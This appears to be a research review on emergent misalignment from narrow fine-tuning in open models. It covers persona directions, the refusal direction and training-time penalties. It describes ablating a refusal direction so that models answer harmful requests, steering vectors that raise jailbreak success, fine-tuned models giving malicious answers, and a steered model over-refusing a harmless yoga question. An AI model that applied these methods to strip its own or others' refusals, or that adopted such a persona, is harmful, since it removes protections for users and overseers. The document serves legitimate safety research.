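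These results are hard to reconcile with the toxic persona latent, whose activation rose in GPT-4o after training on either advice or code. The two methods may isolate different things. An average difference between two sets of answers includes everything that distinguishes them, so for a code-trained model it may include how much the answers look like code. The autoencoder learned its latents before any of the fine-tuning, and Wang's group chose among them partly by their average rise in activation across nine datasets. Nobody in these studies has tested this explanation by running both methods on the same models.

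Li, Dai and colleagues also object to the word "persona". They measured how far each evaluation prompt was from the training prompts in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned models gave their most malicious answers to prompts close to the training data. In four models trained on insecure code, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.75. When the researchers instead used a system prompt to tell the original models to be evil, the average was −0.08. They conclude that narrow fine-tuning does not give a model a general evil persona.

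They calculated these correlations on averages over groups of prompts, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would for single prompts. Their conclusion is still plausible if a persona means a character that the model plays all the time. But the same pattern could appear if a direction represented a malicious character that became more active the more a prompt resembled the training data. Their result therefore counts against a complete switch of character, but not against a persona direction as this report uses the term.

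Drake and Eberstadt report that a persona direction causes misalignment in Qwen2.5 models, and *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* describes a search for similar features in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Two models with similar directions may still produce them differently. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether such models rely on the same attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

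### The refusal direction

The best-known evidence on refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed several candidate directions by subtracting average activations at different layers and tokens, then chose the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. The researchers counted stock refusal phrases and separately used a safety classifier to check whether the answers were unsafe, since a model can stop apologising without saying anything harmful. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and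 potentially harmful".

This experiment shows that one direction can switch refusal off and on, but not that refusal has only one dimension. Wollschläger and colleagues argue in *The Geometry of Refusal* (2025) that it has more than one. Li, Fastowski and colleagues note this argument in their review of earlier work in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026).

The two positions are compatible. Suppose a model has two refusal coordinates, $a$ and $b$, and refuses whenever $a+b>3$. A harmful request gives $a=b=2$, so the model refuses. Removing either coordinate reduces the sum to 2, and the model complies. On a harmless request both coordinates are zero, and adding 4 to either one causes a refusal. A researcher who had found only $a$ could easily mistake it for the whole mechanism, because it passes both tests.

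The refusal direction may also mix two concepts, that a request is harmful and that the model is about to refuse it. Harmful and harmless instructions usually differ in both respects, so the difference between their average activations would include both. In the yoga example, the added direction may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have triggered a refusal that the model then justified. To separate the concepts, researchers need cases where only one is present, such as harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

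Clamping a direction that mostly represents harmfulness might therefore do little to protect refusal. After harmful fine-tuning, the model could still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

### Do the persona and refusal directions overlap?

If the persona direction pointed partly opposite to the refusal direction, adding it would make a model both more malicious and less likely to refuse. Blocking either direction would also partly block the other, so two separate mechanisms could look like one.

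Li, Fastowski and colleagues measured this kind of overlap for other behaviours. They built steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness from multiple-choice answers that did or did not show the trait. They then steered six models with these vectors, tested them on harmful requests, and compared each vector with the refusal direction. Steering often changed the share of unsafe answers, raising it by as much as 57 percentage points or lowering it by as much as 50. In one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards self-awareness raised the share from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak prompt.

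The angle between the vector and the refusal direction predicted much of this effect. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made the jailbreak work better. For one simple type of jailbreak, the correlation between the cosine of this angle and the change in jailbreak success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. There was no such relationship in the smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters. Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced the vectors' effect on jailbreak success, so the overlap was probably a cause of the unsafe answers.

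A trait's meaning poorly predicted how its vector overlapped with refusal. A vector for hostility to LGBTQ people pointed towards refusal and made jailbreaks less successful, while the one for self-awareness did the opposite. A malicious persona therefore does not necessarily point away from refusal just because both concern bad behaviour.

These vectors did not come from emergently misaligned models, so they can't settle the question for the persona direction itself. A direct test would compare the persona and refusal directions at the same layer of the same model. If they overlapped, researchers could remove the refusal component from the persona direction and check whether adding the remainder still caused misalignment.

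The evidence from GPT-4o is indirect and somewhat mixed. Wang and colleagues compared the toxic persona latent's peak activation on random pairs of prompts. Jailbreaks that asked the model to play an unrestricted character produced a higher peak than ordinary instructions in 96% of pairs, and a higher peak than another kind of jailbreak in 93%. A malicious character may therefore be one way around refusal. But insecure-code training also raises the latent, and Betley's insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests. Any overlap between persona and refusal seems too weak, at least in GPT-4o, for narrow fine-tuning to remove refusals along with good character.

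### Why these tests can't show what training needs

Adding or removing a direction in a finished model tests whether that model uses it, while blocking the direction during training tests whether the optimiser can produce the same behaviour without it.

In the example with two refusal coordinates, removing $a$ from the finished model stops it from refusing. But if researchers hold $a$ at 2 while they train the model on harmful data, the optimiser can still reduce $b$ from 2 to 0. The sum is then 2 and the model complies. The test on the finished model correctly showed that the model used $a$, but wrongly suggested that holding $a$ during training would preserve refusal.

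Something similar could happen with the persona direction. Narrow fine-tuning may strengthen it because that is the easiest way to fit the data. If so, removing the direction after training will reduce misalignment. But if the direction is unavailable from the start of training, the optimiser may strengthen another one with much the same effect. The ten latents that Wang's group found are obvious candidates.

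A direction extracted after training may also be downstream of what training changed. Soligo's group studied this with a rank-one LoRA update, which can write to the residual stream along only one fixed vector. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a cosine of only 0.04 between that vector and the persona direction. Removing the persona direction from what the update wrote reduced misalignment only from 17% to 13%, whereas removing it from the activations at every layer had almost eliminated misalignment.

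The likely reason is that later layers convert the update into movement along the persona direction. By layer 40, the change in the activations had a cosine of 0.42 with that direction. If so, the direction matters a good deal to the model's answers, even though the trained weights write little along it directly. This would also help explain why projecting the persona subspace out of the activations had an effect in the persona-subspace study, while filtering it out of the weight gradient did not.

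A weak effect in a finished model can also be misleading. In that study, removing the persona subspace worked much less well after training than during it. By the end of training, its effects may have spread into other directions. The comparison does not prove this, because removing the subspace during training also eliminated the narrow behaviour.

Wang and colleagues addressed the question about training more directly by measuring the loss. They added the toxic persona latent to the original GPT-4o, without changing its weights, and checked how well the model predicted the fine-tuning answers. The loss fell on every incorrect-advice dataset and rose on almost every correct one. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss directly by strengthening the latent. But the measurement doesn't show how far fine-tuning could reduce the loss in other ways if the latent could not be strengthened.

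## Qwen2.5-32B: removing the persona direction, and steering away from it

Drake and Eberstadt tested this more directly by making the persona direction unavailable while training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Misalignment fell by about two-thirds. When they instead steered a smaller model's activations away from the persona direction throughout training on bad medical advice, misalignment doubled.

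### Concept ablation fine-tuning

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method used in the first experiment. The method needs two training runs. The first produces a misaligned model, and researchers compare its activations with those of the original. They extract candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Someone then has to interpret the candidates and choose the ones that look related to misalignment. The second run projects the chosen directions out of the activations on every forward pass.

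Later papers report that misalignment fell about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming version of the model, and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the size of the effect varies several-fold depending on whether the directions come from principal components or an autoencoder. Interpreting the directions before removing them also matters a good deal. When Casademunt's group removed the leading principal components without interpreting them, the model lost its misalignment but also its ability to do the intended task.

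They also found that adding 100 benign examples to the training data worked about as well, so the method is most useful to someone who can't change the data.

Drake and Eberstadt skip the search and remove a single direction, but they still have to produce a misaligned model first to extract it.

### Projection during training on insecure code

The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B was fine-tuned on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA. During training, the persona direction was projected out of a band of late layers on every forward pass. A control run projected out a random direction instead. Both projections were switched off before testing.

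Ordinary LoRA training produced misaligned answers 4.75% of the time. The rate was 1.6% with the persona direction removed and 4.4% with the random direction removed. Models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, which can make them look better aligned than they are, so Drake and Eberstadt also calculated the rates for coherent prose alone. These were 2.0% with the persona direction removed and 5.1% with the random one removed.

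With 800 answers per model, the overall rates correspond to about 13 misaligned answers against 35, a gap too large to be explained by the sampling of answers. But each condition had only one training run, and runs vary. Elsewhere in the study, one LoRA run on insecure code, without any intervention, gave only one misaligned answer out of 251 coherent prose answers. Two more pairs of runs would make the result much more convincing.

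The paper concludes that the model still learned to write insecure code when the persona direction was removed. Its text gives an insecure-code rate of 8.0% for that model and 10.4% for the model with the random direction removed. A figure caption gives the same two rates in the opposite order, so it is unclear which belongs to which model. The caption also gives 27.8% for the model trained without removing any direction. If that number is comparable, removing either direction cut the rate by more than half, and the model kept the skill only relative to the random control.

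The most important comparison holds whichever way round the numbers go. The two projected models wrote insecure code at similar rates, but only the persona projection reduced misalignment much. A general failure to learn the narrow task therefore can't explain the reduction.

This makes the experiment more informative about selectivity than the one in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, where projection eliminated both misalignment and the narrow behaviour. The effect was weaker here, though, because 1.6% of answers were still misaligned, while models that Drake and Eberstadt trained on harmless, secure code gave no misaligned answers in this comparison. The projection covered one direction in some of the layers, and the remaining misalignment may have come through other directions or layers.

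### Steering away made the misalignment worse

In the second experiment, Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice. Throughout training, they subtracted a fixed multiple of the persona direction from the activations. They tried two strengths, and compared the stronger one with steering along a random direction of the same length.

| Steering during training | Misaligned, first seed | Range over three seeds |
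|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 21.8–26.8% |
| Away from the persona, strength 2 | 37.8% | not given |
| Away from the persona, strength 4 | 51.2% | 48.0–51.2% |
| Along a random direction | 15.5% | 15.5–19.4% |

Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average across three seeds, and by at least 23 percentage points in each. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes this as a single-seed result, but Drake and Eberstadt now report all three seeds, which puts it among the better replicated findings in their study.

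In the control, random steering left misalignment at or below each seed's baseline, so disturbing the activations did not by itself make the model worse. If anything, it seems to have interfered slightly with what the model learned from the medical data.

Drake and Eberstadt propose that the optimiser compensated for the steering by raising the underlying persona coordinate, and that the increase remained when the steering stopped. The results at the two strengths fit this well, since each additional two units of steering added about 13 or 14 points of misalignment. Measuring the persona coordinate in the finished models with the steering off would test the explanation more directly. If it is right, the coordinate should be higher in the steered models, and higher at strength 4 than at strength 2.

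They conclude that removing the persona direction is not a general remedy and can backfire with openly harmful data such as bad medical advice. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because they steered away from the direction instead of removing it. When the direction is projected out, raising the coordinate along it doesn't lower the training loss, so the compensation should not occur, at least at the projected layers.

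There is also some evidence that projection can work on openly bad advice. In the persona-subspace study, projection eliminated misalignment from reckless financial advice, although the model had 14 billion parameters and was trained with LoRA. The missing experiment is projection during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, ideally in the same 7B model and with the same direction.

### The fall from 21.4% to 9.8% happened after training

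A later account, in an appendix to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, suggests that this experiment has already been done. After describing the LoRA result above, the appendix reports that "the same ablation" under full fine-tuning at 32 billion parameters reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. It then argues that the choice between projection and steering must explain why one intervention helped and the other backfired.

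Drake and Eberstadt got those figures by first training Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice in the ordinary way, then projecting out the persona direction while the trained model generated its answers. Their experiment differs from the steering one in timing and model size as well as in the operation. Projection and steering are mathematically distinct, but these two results can't show that this distinction explains the difference between them.

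The finished-model experiment does show that the misaligned model uses the persona direction. Removing a random direction left misalignment near 22%. The main test, which removed the persona direction from only a late band of layers, lowered misalignment. Removing it from every layer lowered misalignment further, to 3.1%, but also reduced coherence somewhat.

Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of persona directions may explain why a code-trained model's direction did not work on the medical model. They compared directions from four kinds of training data after whitening, which rescales the activations so that high-variance directions don't dominate the comparison. The cosine similarity between the code and medical directions was 0.27, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12, whereas directions from repeated training runs on the same code data had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84.

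Whitening reduced the cosine similarity between the directions for bad financial advice and dangerous sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. Some of the high similarities that other groups have found between persona directions may therefore reflect the general shape of a model's activations more than a shared representation of misalignment.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Whether insecure code causes misalignment in these models depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt trained the instruction-tuned model and its base model, the version before instruction tuning, on insecure code and on secure code.

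| Starting model | Method | Misaligned after insecure code | Difference from secure code, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | LoRA | 3.41% | +3.31 (0.84 to 6.28) |
| Instruction-tuned | Full | 0.34% | +0.16 (−0.06 to 0.47) |
| Base | LoRA | 1.84% | +1.41 (0.47 to 2.78) |
| Base | Full | 0.06% | −0.03 (−0.28 to 0.16) |

The contrast held in four further training runs for each combination. After full fine-tuning, no more than 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned at any learning rate or number of passes through the data tried. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the model's answers misaligned, so the method does not protect the model in general.

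Within LoRA, lower ranks caused more misalignment, even though a higher rank gives training more ways to change the model. The rate was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt think that a low-rank update has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training uses the persona the model already has. That persona is somewhat good at producing insecure code, but using it also produces its other bad behaviour. They think a higher-rank update can build the separate mechanism without using the persona.

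They tested two other explanations for the low rate after full fine-tuning. One was that the model had first taken on the persona and then suppressed it. In that case, misalignment should have appeared early in training and then faded, but it stayed at or below 0.75% at all eight checkpoints, including one at step 11, when most of the answers were still prose.

The other possibility was that full fine-tuning changes the weights too much for training to reach the persona. Drake and Eberstadt added a penalty on the distance between the new and old weights, at several strengths. Misalignment stayed between 0.12% and 1.12%, so the penalty did not push the optimiser towards the persona. It clearly did constrain training, as the insecure-code rate fell from 9.9% to zero.

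Their results don't exclude the simpler possibility that full fine-tuning taught the model little about writing insecure code. At the end of training, 10.8% of the measured code was insecure, compared with 9.7% for the model trained on secure code. The average security scores differ a little more, at 32.0 against 37.2, but the gap is still modest. Betley's GPT-4o model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks, though the measures differ, since the Qwen figures seem to come from code that the models wrote in reply to general questions. Still, one would want clearer evidence that the model learned the narrow task before concluding that it did so without the persona.

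The effect of rank may also be particular to this model. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the series in the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Gulati and Raval, who found the opposite pattern in a model that handles images and text, where misalignment grew steadily with the size of the LoRA update. It also cites Dickson's experiment with insecure code in nine open models, in which 0.68% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. A rate near zero is therefore fairly ordinary for open models trained on this dataset and may not need a special explanation.

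GPT-4o poses the opposite problem, since full fine-tuning on insecure code did make it misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt hypothesize that insecure code lies closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but they can't examine GPT-4o's activations to check.

### Distance, capacity and the loss-slope probe

Their general account combines distance, which is how far the easiest solution to the training task lies from broad misalignment, with capacity, which is how freely the training method can change the model. When the task is distant, the optimiser uses the persona as a shortcut if capacity is low and builds a separate mechanism if capacity is high. When the task is close, fitting the data leads to broad misalignment whether capacity is low or high. In Qwen, insecure code is supposed to be the distant task and bad medical advice the close one.

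Distance is the weaker half of the account, because it barely differed between medical advice and code when the researchers measured it directly. Li and colleagues provide some support for the general idea, having found a link between malicious answers and closeness to the training data across 12 combinations of model and dataset. But they measured the distance between prompts and training data, which is not the quantity Drake and Eberstadt need.

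Li and colleagues also suggest a simpler reason why medical advice and code differ, which is the format of the data. They rewrote medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code version produced less misalignment in every model they tested, by 52.5% on average. The standard evaluation questions look like requests for advice, so a model trained on advice may be more likely to show its new behaviour when answering them. Format could therefore account for part of what Drake and Eberstadt call distance.

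To test the shortcut idea, Drake and Eberstadt measured how a small push along the persona direction $\hat p$ changes the training loss:

$$s=\left.\frac{d}{da}\,\mathcal L(h+a\hat p)\right|_{a=0}.$$

A negative slope $s$ means that pushing the model towards the persona makes the training answers easier to predict. Before fine-tuning, the instruction-tuned model's slope on insecure code was −0.52 for the persona direction and about zero for a random direction. The optimiser could therefore reduce the loss by strengthening the persona, as Wang's group had found for bad advice in GPT-4o.

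But the slope on secure code was −0.37, so most of the benefit does not depend on the code being insecure. The direction came from models trained on code, and it may partly represent a general readiness to write code. Only the difference of 0.15 between the two slopes could explain why insecure code strengthens the persona and secure code does not.

After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope was −0.004, and pushing the activations in either direction changed the loss by at most 0.01. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the persona shortcut was no longer useful to the model. They then made the same measurement after full fine-tuning on three kinds of bad advice, and used another model to rate how openly harmful each dataset was.

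| Training data | Harmfulness rating | Size of the slope after training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |

Open harmfulness doesn't determine the amount of misalignment, since the dataset with the highest rating caused less misalignment than either of the other kinds of advice. The slope puts all four datasets in the right order, but a random ordering would do the same one time in 24, and each dataset had only one training run. Drake and Eberstadt call the screen tentative. It also requires a finished fine-tuned model, which one could instead test directly for misalignment.

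Another weakness is that the 7B model's slope was only 0.013 after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, even though about 24% of its answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt say medical misalignment can arise directly in this model, without the persona as a strong shortcut.

The slope could also be small because training has already raised the persona coordinate to the value that best fits the data. At that value, the slope is close to zero even if the model depends on the persona. Steering away from the persona would then cause training to push the coordinate back towards that value, as the compensation explanation of the backfire requires. This would reconcile the small slope with the steering result, but a small slope would then be poor evidence that a model is not using the persona.

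The medical model's misalignment doesn't reduce to one direction either. Drake and Eberstadt took the change that full fine-tuning had made to the 32B version's weights, kept only its largest components, and then added more back. Misalignment rose steadily with the number of components and approached its full level only after they had restored many. Steering against one direction leaves the optimiser many other parts of the update to adjust.

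### Movement back towards the base model

Drake and Eberstadt tested the erosion account by measuring how far fine-tuning moved each model along the persona axis and the alignment axis, which runs from the base model to the instruction-tuned one.

All four fine-tuned versions of the instruction-tuned model moved back towards the base model at nearly the same angle, but the distances they moved are more informative.

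| Fine-tuning | Movement along the alignment axis | Cosine with the persona axis |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, insecure code | −58.8 | +0.112 |
| LoRA, secure code | −62.2 | +0.001 |
| Full, insecure code | −123.1 | −0.104 |
| Full, secure code | −117.2 | −0.052 |

Full fine-tuning moved the model about twice as far back along this axis as LoRA did, but caused almost no misalignment. LoRA moved the model back slightly further on secure code than on insecure code, but only the insecure code made it misaligned. If this movement were enough to cause emergent misalignment, full fine-tuning should have caused more of it than LoRA, and secure code more than insecure code.

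The base-model results point in the same direction. LoRA training on insecure code also made the base model more misaligned than training on secure code did, even though the base model had never been instruction-tuned and so had little alignment training to lose.

The movement towards the persona is small. A cosine of 0.112 means that a little over 1% of the squared length of the change lies along the persona axis. The cosine is still about eight times the typical value for a random direction in 5,120 dimensions. The researchers extracted the axis from some of the same LoRA models they then measured, which could have inflated the number, but the movement towards the persona appeared in all five LoRA runs on insecure code. Across four seeds of full fine-tuning, secure and insecure code both moved the model slightly away from the persona, by similar amounts, so the apparent difference between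 them in the table did not replicate.

These results don't rule out the loss of something more specific, such as the assistant latent that OpenAI used to re-align its models. An average over everything that instruction tuning changed could easily miss such a loss.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the persona subspace had an average cosine of 0.565 with a direction that represents the assistant character, so the projection might have worked by disturbing the assistant. The study repeated the training after making the subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction, and misalignment was still 0.0%, which is good evidence that the effect did not depend on this overlap.

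Some researchers still favour the erosion account, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adopts explicitly. Drake and Eberstadt's measurements make the broad version hard to defend for Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on insecure code, but a narrower claim that a particular part of alignment training erodes would need its own test.

The alignment axis is much less informative about safety removal, because it combines refusal with many other things and none of the study's main results measures refusals. The movement back towards the base model after secure-code training would fit Qi's finding that harmless data can weaken refusals, but it could equally come from the model learning to answer in code.

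To connect these measurements to refusal, researchers would need to extract the refusal direction from the same model, measure how far each kind of training moved the activations along it, and count how many harmful requests the fine-tuned models refused. They would also need a fine-tune on harmful requests with compliant answers, which Drake and Eberstadt did not include. Their projection experiment shows that blocking the persona direction can reduce emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code, but not whether it would help a model keep refusing under harmful fine-tuning.

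## Llama-3.1-8B: penalising the features that carry misalignment

Drake and Eberstadt removed one direction. In *BLOCK-EM*, Muhammed Ustaomeroglu and Guannan Qu put a softer constraint on more of the model. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad advice and penalised changes in 20 latents that had passed tests for causing misalignment. The model still learned to give the bad advice, but the penalty prevented most of the misalignment during one pass through the training data. The misalignment returned with further passes.

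### Choosing the latents

Ustaomeroglu and Qu first trained a misaligned model with LoRA on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. They ran it and the original model on 44 general prompts from Wang's group, which had used a similar comparison to link latents to misalignment in GPT-4o. They measured activations at layer 20 of 32 using a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 latents.

They first measured how much fine-tuning had changed each latent's average activation, then kept the 250 latents with the largest increases and the 250 with the largest decreases.

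A shift in a latent could be a side effect of fine-tuning, so they tested each latent by steering. They steered the original model in the direction fine-tuning had moved the latent and measured how much misalignment this induced. Then they steered the misaligned model in the opposite direction and measured how much misalignment this removed. A latent's score is the increase plus the decrease. For example, if steering raised misalignment from 0% to 15% in the original model and lowered it from 40% to 30% in the misaligned one, the score would be 25 percentage points. They tested up to 80 latents, half from each group.

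That test used one steering strength for every latent, but some latents need stronger steering than others, and some make the model's text incoherent at lower strengths. So Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried each remaining latent at a range of strengths and scored it at the highest one that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. They chose the 20 highest-scoring latents to penalise. For the main experiments, they instead ranked the latents by repair alone, after dropping any that failed either test, but they report that this made little difference.

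### How the penalty works

This is the one-sided penalty described earlier. It squares the distance a latent has moved from its original value towards misalignment, and ignores movement the other way. Here is an invented example with three latents at one token.

| Latent | Linked to misalignment when it | Original value | Current value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rises | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3² = 0.09 |
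| B | rises | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | falls | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2² = 0.04 |

The total for this token is 0.13. Latent B has moved as far as latent A, but away from misalignment, so it adds nothing. Training averages these totals over the tokens of the training answers, multiplies the average by the penalty strength λ and adds the result to the ordinary loss. With λ at 1,000, an average penalty of 0.13 would add 130 to the loss, far more than the model could subtract by predicting the answers better. The optimiser therefore keeps the latents close to their original values. If the ordinary loss fell by 1 for each unit a latent rose, the latent would settle only 1/(2 × 1,000), or 0.0005, above its original value. In the experiments, the penalty stayed near zero throughout training.

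The penalty has two gaps. It acts at layer 20, so its gradient never reaches layers 21 to 32, which are trained only on the ordinary loss. It also covers only the training answers, which are all about finance, so the method relies on the latents staying low when the model answers other questions.

### Results after one pass through the data

Two language models graded the severity of answers to 29 prompts that had not been used to choose the latents. Grades ran from 1 to 5, and answers with a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned.

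Without the penalty, 40% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. A penalty strength of 1,000 reduced the misaligned share to 21% with almost no incoherence. At 100,000, only 2.8% of answers were misaligned, but 12% were incoherent. Refusals stayed rare, so the drop in misalignment was not just the result of the model refusing to answer.

The judges' incoherent category includes satirical and absurd answers, so it might include some sarcastically malicious ones. This is slightly awkward because several of the latents that cause misalignment in GPT-4o relate to sarcasm. But even if every incoherent answer at the highest strength were misaligned, the misaligned total would be about 15%, far below 40%.

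Much of the incoherence seems to come from the layers after the penalty. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only the earlier ones, misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, incoherence stayed near its unpenalised level, and the model learned the financial task as well as before. The penalty is therefore unlikely to work by impairing training in general.

The judges also separately graded how incorrect the financial advice was. At a penalty strength of 1,000, the model gave bad advice about as often as it did without the penalty, and it still gave bad advice fairly reliably at higher strengths. *BLOCK-EM* therefore provides better evidence than the persona-subspace study that a model can learn a harmful narrow task without becoming harmful more broadly.

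However, with 29 prompts, each one accounts for about 3.4 percentage points of the misalignment rate. The prompts also mix several behaviours, including deception, power-seeking and illegal recommendations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that scores such behaviours separately, finds that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one of them. Finally, the prompts contain no cues from the financial training data, although the work of Dubiński and colleagues suggests looking for leftover misalignment in responses to prompts with such cues.

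Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried penalising any change in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence. For the same reduction in misalignment, this usually harmed performance on the narrow task more than targeting particular latents did. The targeted penalty therefore seems to have an advantage over keeping the whole model close to its original behaviour.

### The same latents work on other training data

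The researchers then penalised the same 20 finance latents while training on other bad data, including health, legal and career advice and vulnerable code. At a penalty strength of 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average across six domains. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow tasks fell by 4.14% relative to training without the penalty. Penalising latents chosen from a health-advice model also reduced misalignment from financial training.

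This is a little surprising, since Li and colleagues and Drake and Eberstadt both found that directions from code-trained models did not help models trained on medical advice. The selection procedure may explain this, because a latent that represents only code or finance should fail the steering tests on general prompts. Another possible reason is that the penalty acts during training, while those failures came from removing a direction from a finished model.

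Repeating the whole pipeline in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, each with its own autoencoder and latents, also produced large reductions in misalignment. The result therefore doesn't depend on one model or one feature dictionary.

A larger set of 42 latents did better still, but the paper gives inconsistent figures. Depending on the passage, misalignment falls by between 95% and 98%, and performance on the narrow task improves by either about 25% or about 40%. It is unclear why a penalty would make a model better at giving bad advice. Until the figures agree, the results for the main set of 20 are safer to cite.

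### Which latents matter, and in which direction

Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, but this is a weak control, for much the same reason as the random subspaces in earlier experiments. Most latents in a sparse autoencoder are inactive most of the time, so penalising 20 random ones probably constrains very little.

A more informative control penalised the 20 latents that fine-tuning had shifted most, selected without the steering tests. This reduced misalignment only partly, so the steering tests added information that the size of the shift alone did not provide.

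Ustaomeroglu and Qu also kept the same 20 latents but shuffled which ones they penalised for rising and which for falling. This made the penalty much less effective, as one would expect if it works by blocking particular changes rather than by keeping the latents still.

Penalising only the rising latents, or only the falling ones, was less effective than penalising both. OpenAI had found that subtracting protective latents from GPT-4o usually did little damage on its own. In Llama, though, losing the falling latents during training seems to contribute to misalignment, so blocking only a malicious persona could leave part of the change in place.

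Misalignment fell as the researchers increased the number of penalised latents from one to 20, with a sharp drop at about 13. They suspected that the three latents added just before the drop might be unusually important, but penalising only those three had little effect, so the drop came from penalising enough latents at once.

That doesn't rule out a single persona direction in this model, because an autoencoder can split one direction among several latents. If 13 latents each represented a slightly different version of the same malicious character, the optimiser could strengthen whichever ones the researchers did not penalise. To check, researchers could extract one persona direction from the misaligned model and measure how much of it lies in the span of the 20 latents.

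### Misalignment returns with longer training

The main experiments stop after one pass through the data, or about 92 weight updates. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training with the penalty in place, misalignment gradually returned, even when the penalty was strong. After two passes with a penalty strength of 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned.

The penalty stayed near zero throughout training. The activations of the 20 latents had not risen again on the training answers, so training had produced the misalignment some other way.

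A developer may be able to stop training before this happens. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models trained on insecure code without a penalty had learned 93% of the task on average before misalignment appeared. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in five of seven affected training runs while keeping at least 90% of the task. But a customer who controls the training can continue past that point, so a defence that only delays misalignment offers little protection against someone who wants a misaligned model.

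Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, suggest why continued training might have this effect. They found that a model can learn to give bad advice without becoming generally misaligned, but that the generally misaligned solution achieves a lower loss and is more robust to perturbation. If that holds in Llama, the penalty may steer early training towards the narrow solution, but because the general solution still has a lower loss, further training may slowly move the model back towards it in any way the penalty doesn't prevent.

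### Three explanations for the return

*BLOCK-EM* considers whether the latents changed their meaning, whether the layers after layer 20 learned to bypass the penalty, and whether other features at or before layer 20 carried the misalignment instead.

Feature drift is possible because fine-tuning changes the model but not the autoencoder. A latent that once tracked a malicious character might come to track something harmless, and suppressing it would then do nothing to prevent misalignment. The autoencoder still reconstructed layer-20 activations well in the model where misalignment had returned, which is evidence against drift. Ustaomeroglu and Qu acknowledge that this is only a light check, because good overall reconstruction does not show that 20 particular latents kept their effects. They could have tested this by steering that model with the original latents, but they reused those latents'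 earlier scores.

Misalignment may have returned because layers 21 to 32 learned to respond differently to layer 20's output, which is also how a model could get around a clamp. To test this, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers and repeated the longer training. Misalignment still returned, so it does not require changes in those layers, though such changes may have contributed when the layers were not frozen.

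The remaining possibility is that the 20 latents never covered every feature at layer 20 that can lead to misalignment, and that earlier layers learned to use the features left out. Some evidence for this comes from activation patching, in which researchers replace part of one model's internal state with the corresponding state from another model and see how its behaviour changes.

In one test, they replaced the states at the prompt's tokens, one layer at a time, with those of the original model. This reduced misalignment more at layers before 20 than at later ones. In a second test, they replaced the layer-20 state at each new token as the returned model wrote its answer. Misalignment disappeared, even though the later layers kept their fine-tuned weights. None of the answers were incoherent, and 2% were refusals.

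Together with the freezing experiment, this is strong evidence that the misalignment has already arisen by layer 20. It agrees with *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), which restricted fine-tuning to three consecutive layers or blocks at a time and found that training earlier ones made unsafe behaviour generalise more. Moving Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty to the final layer also made it much less effective, though the autoencoder they used there came from a slightly different version of Llama.

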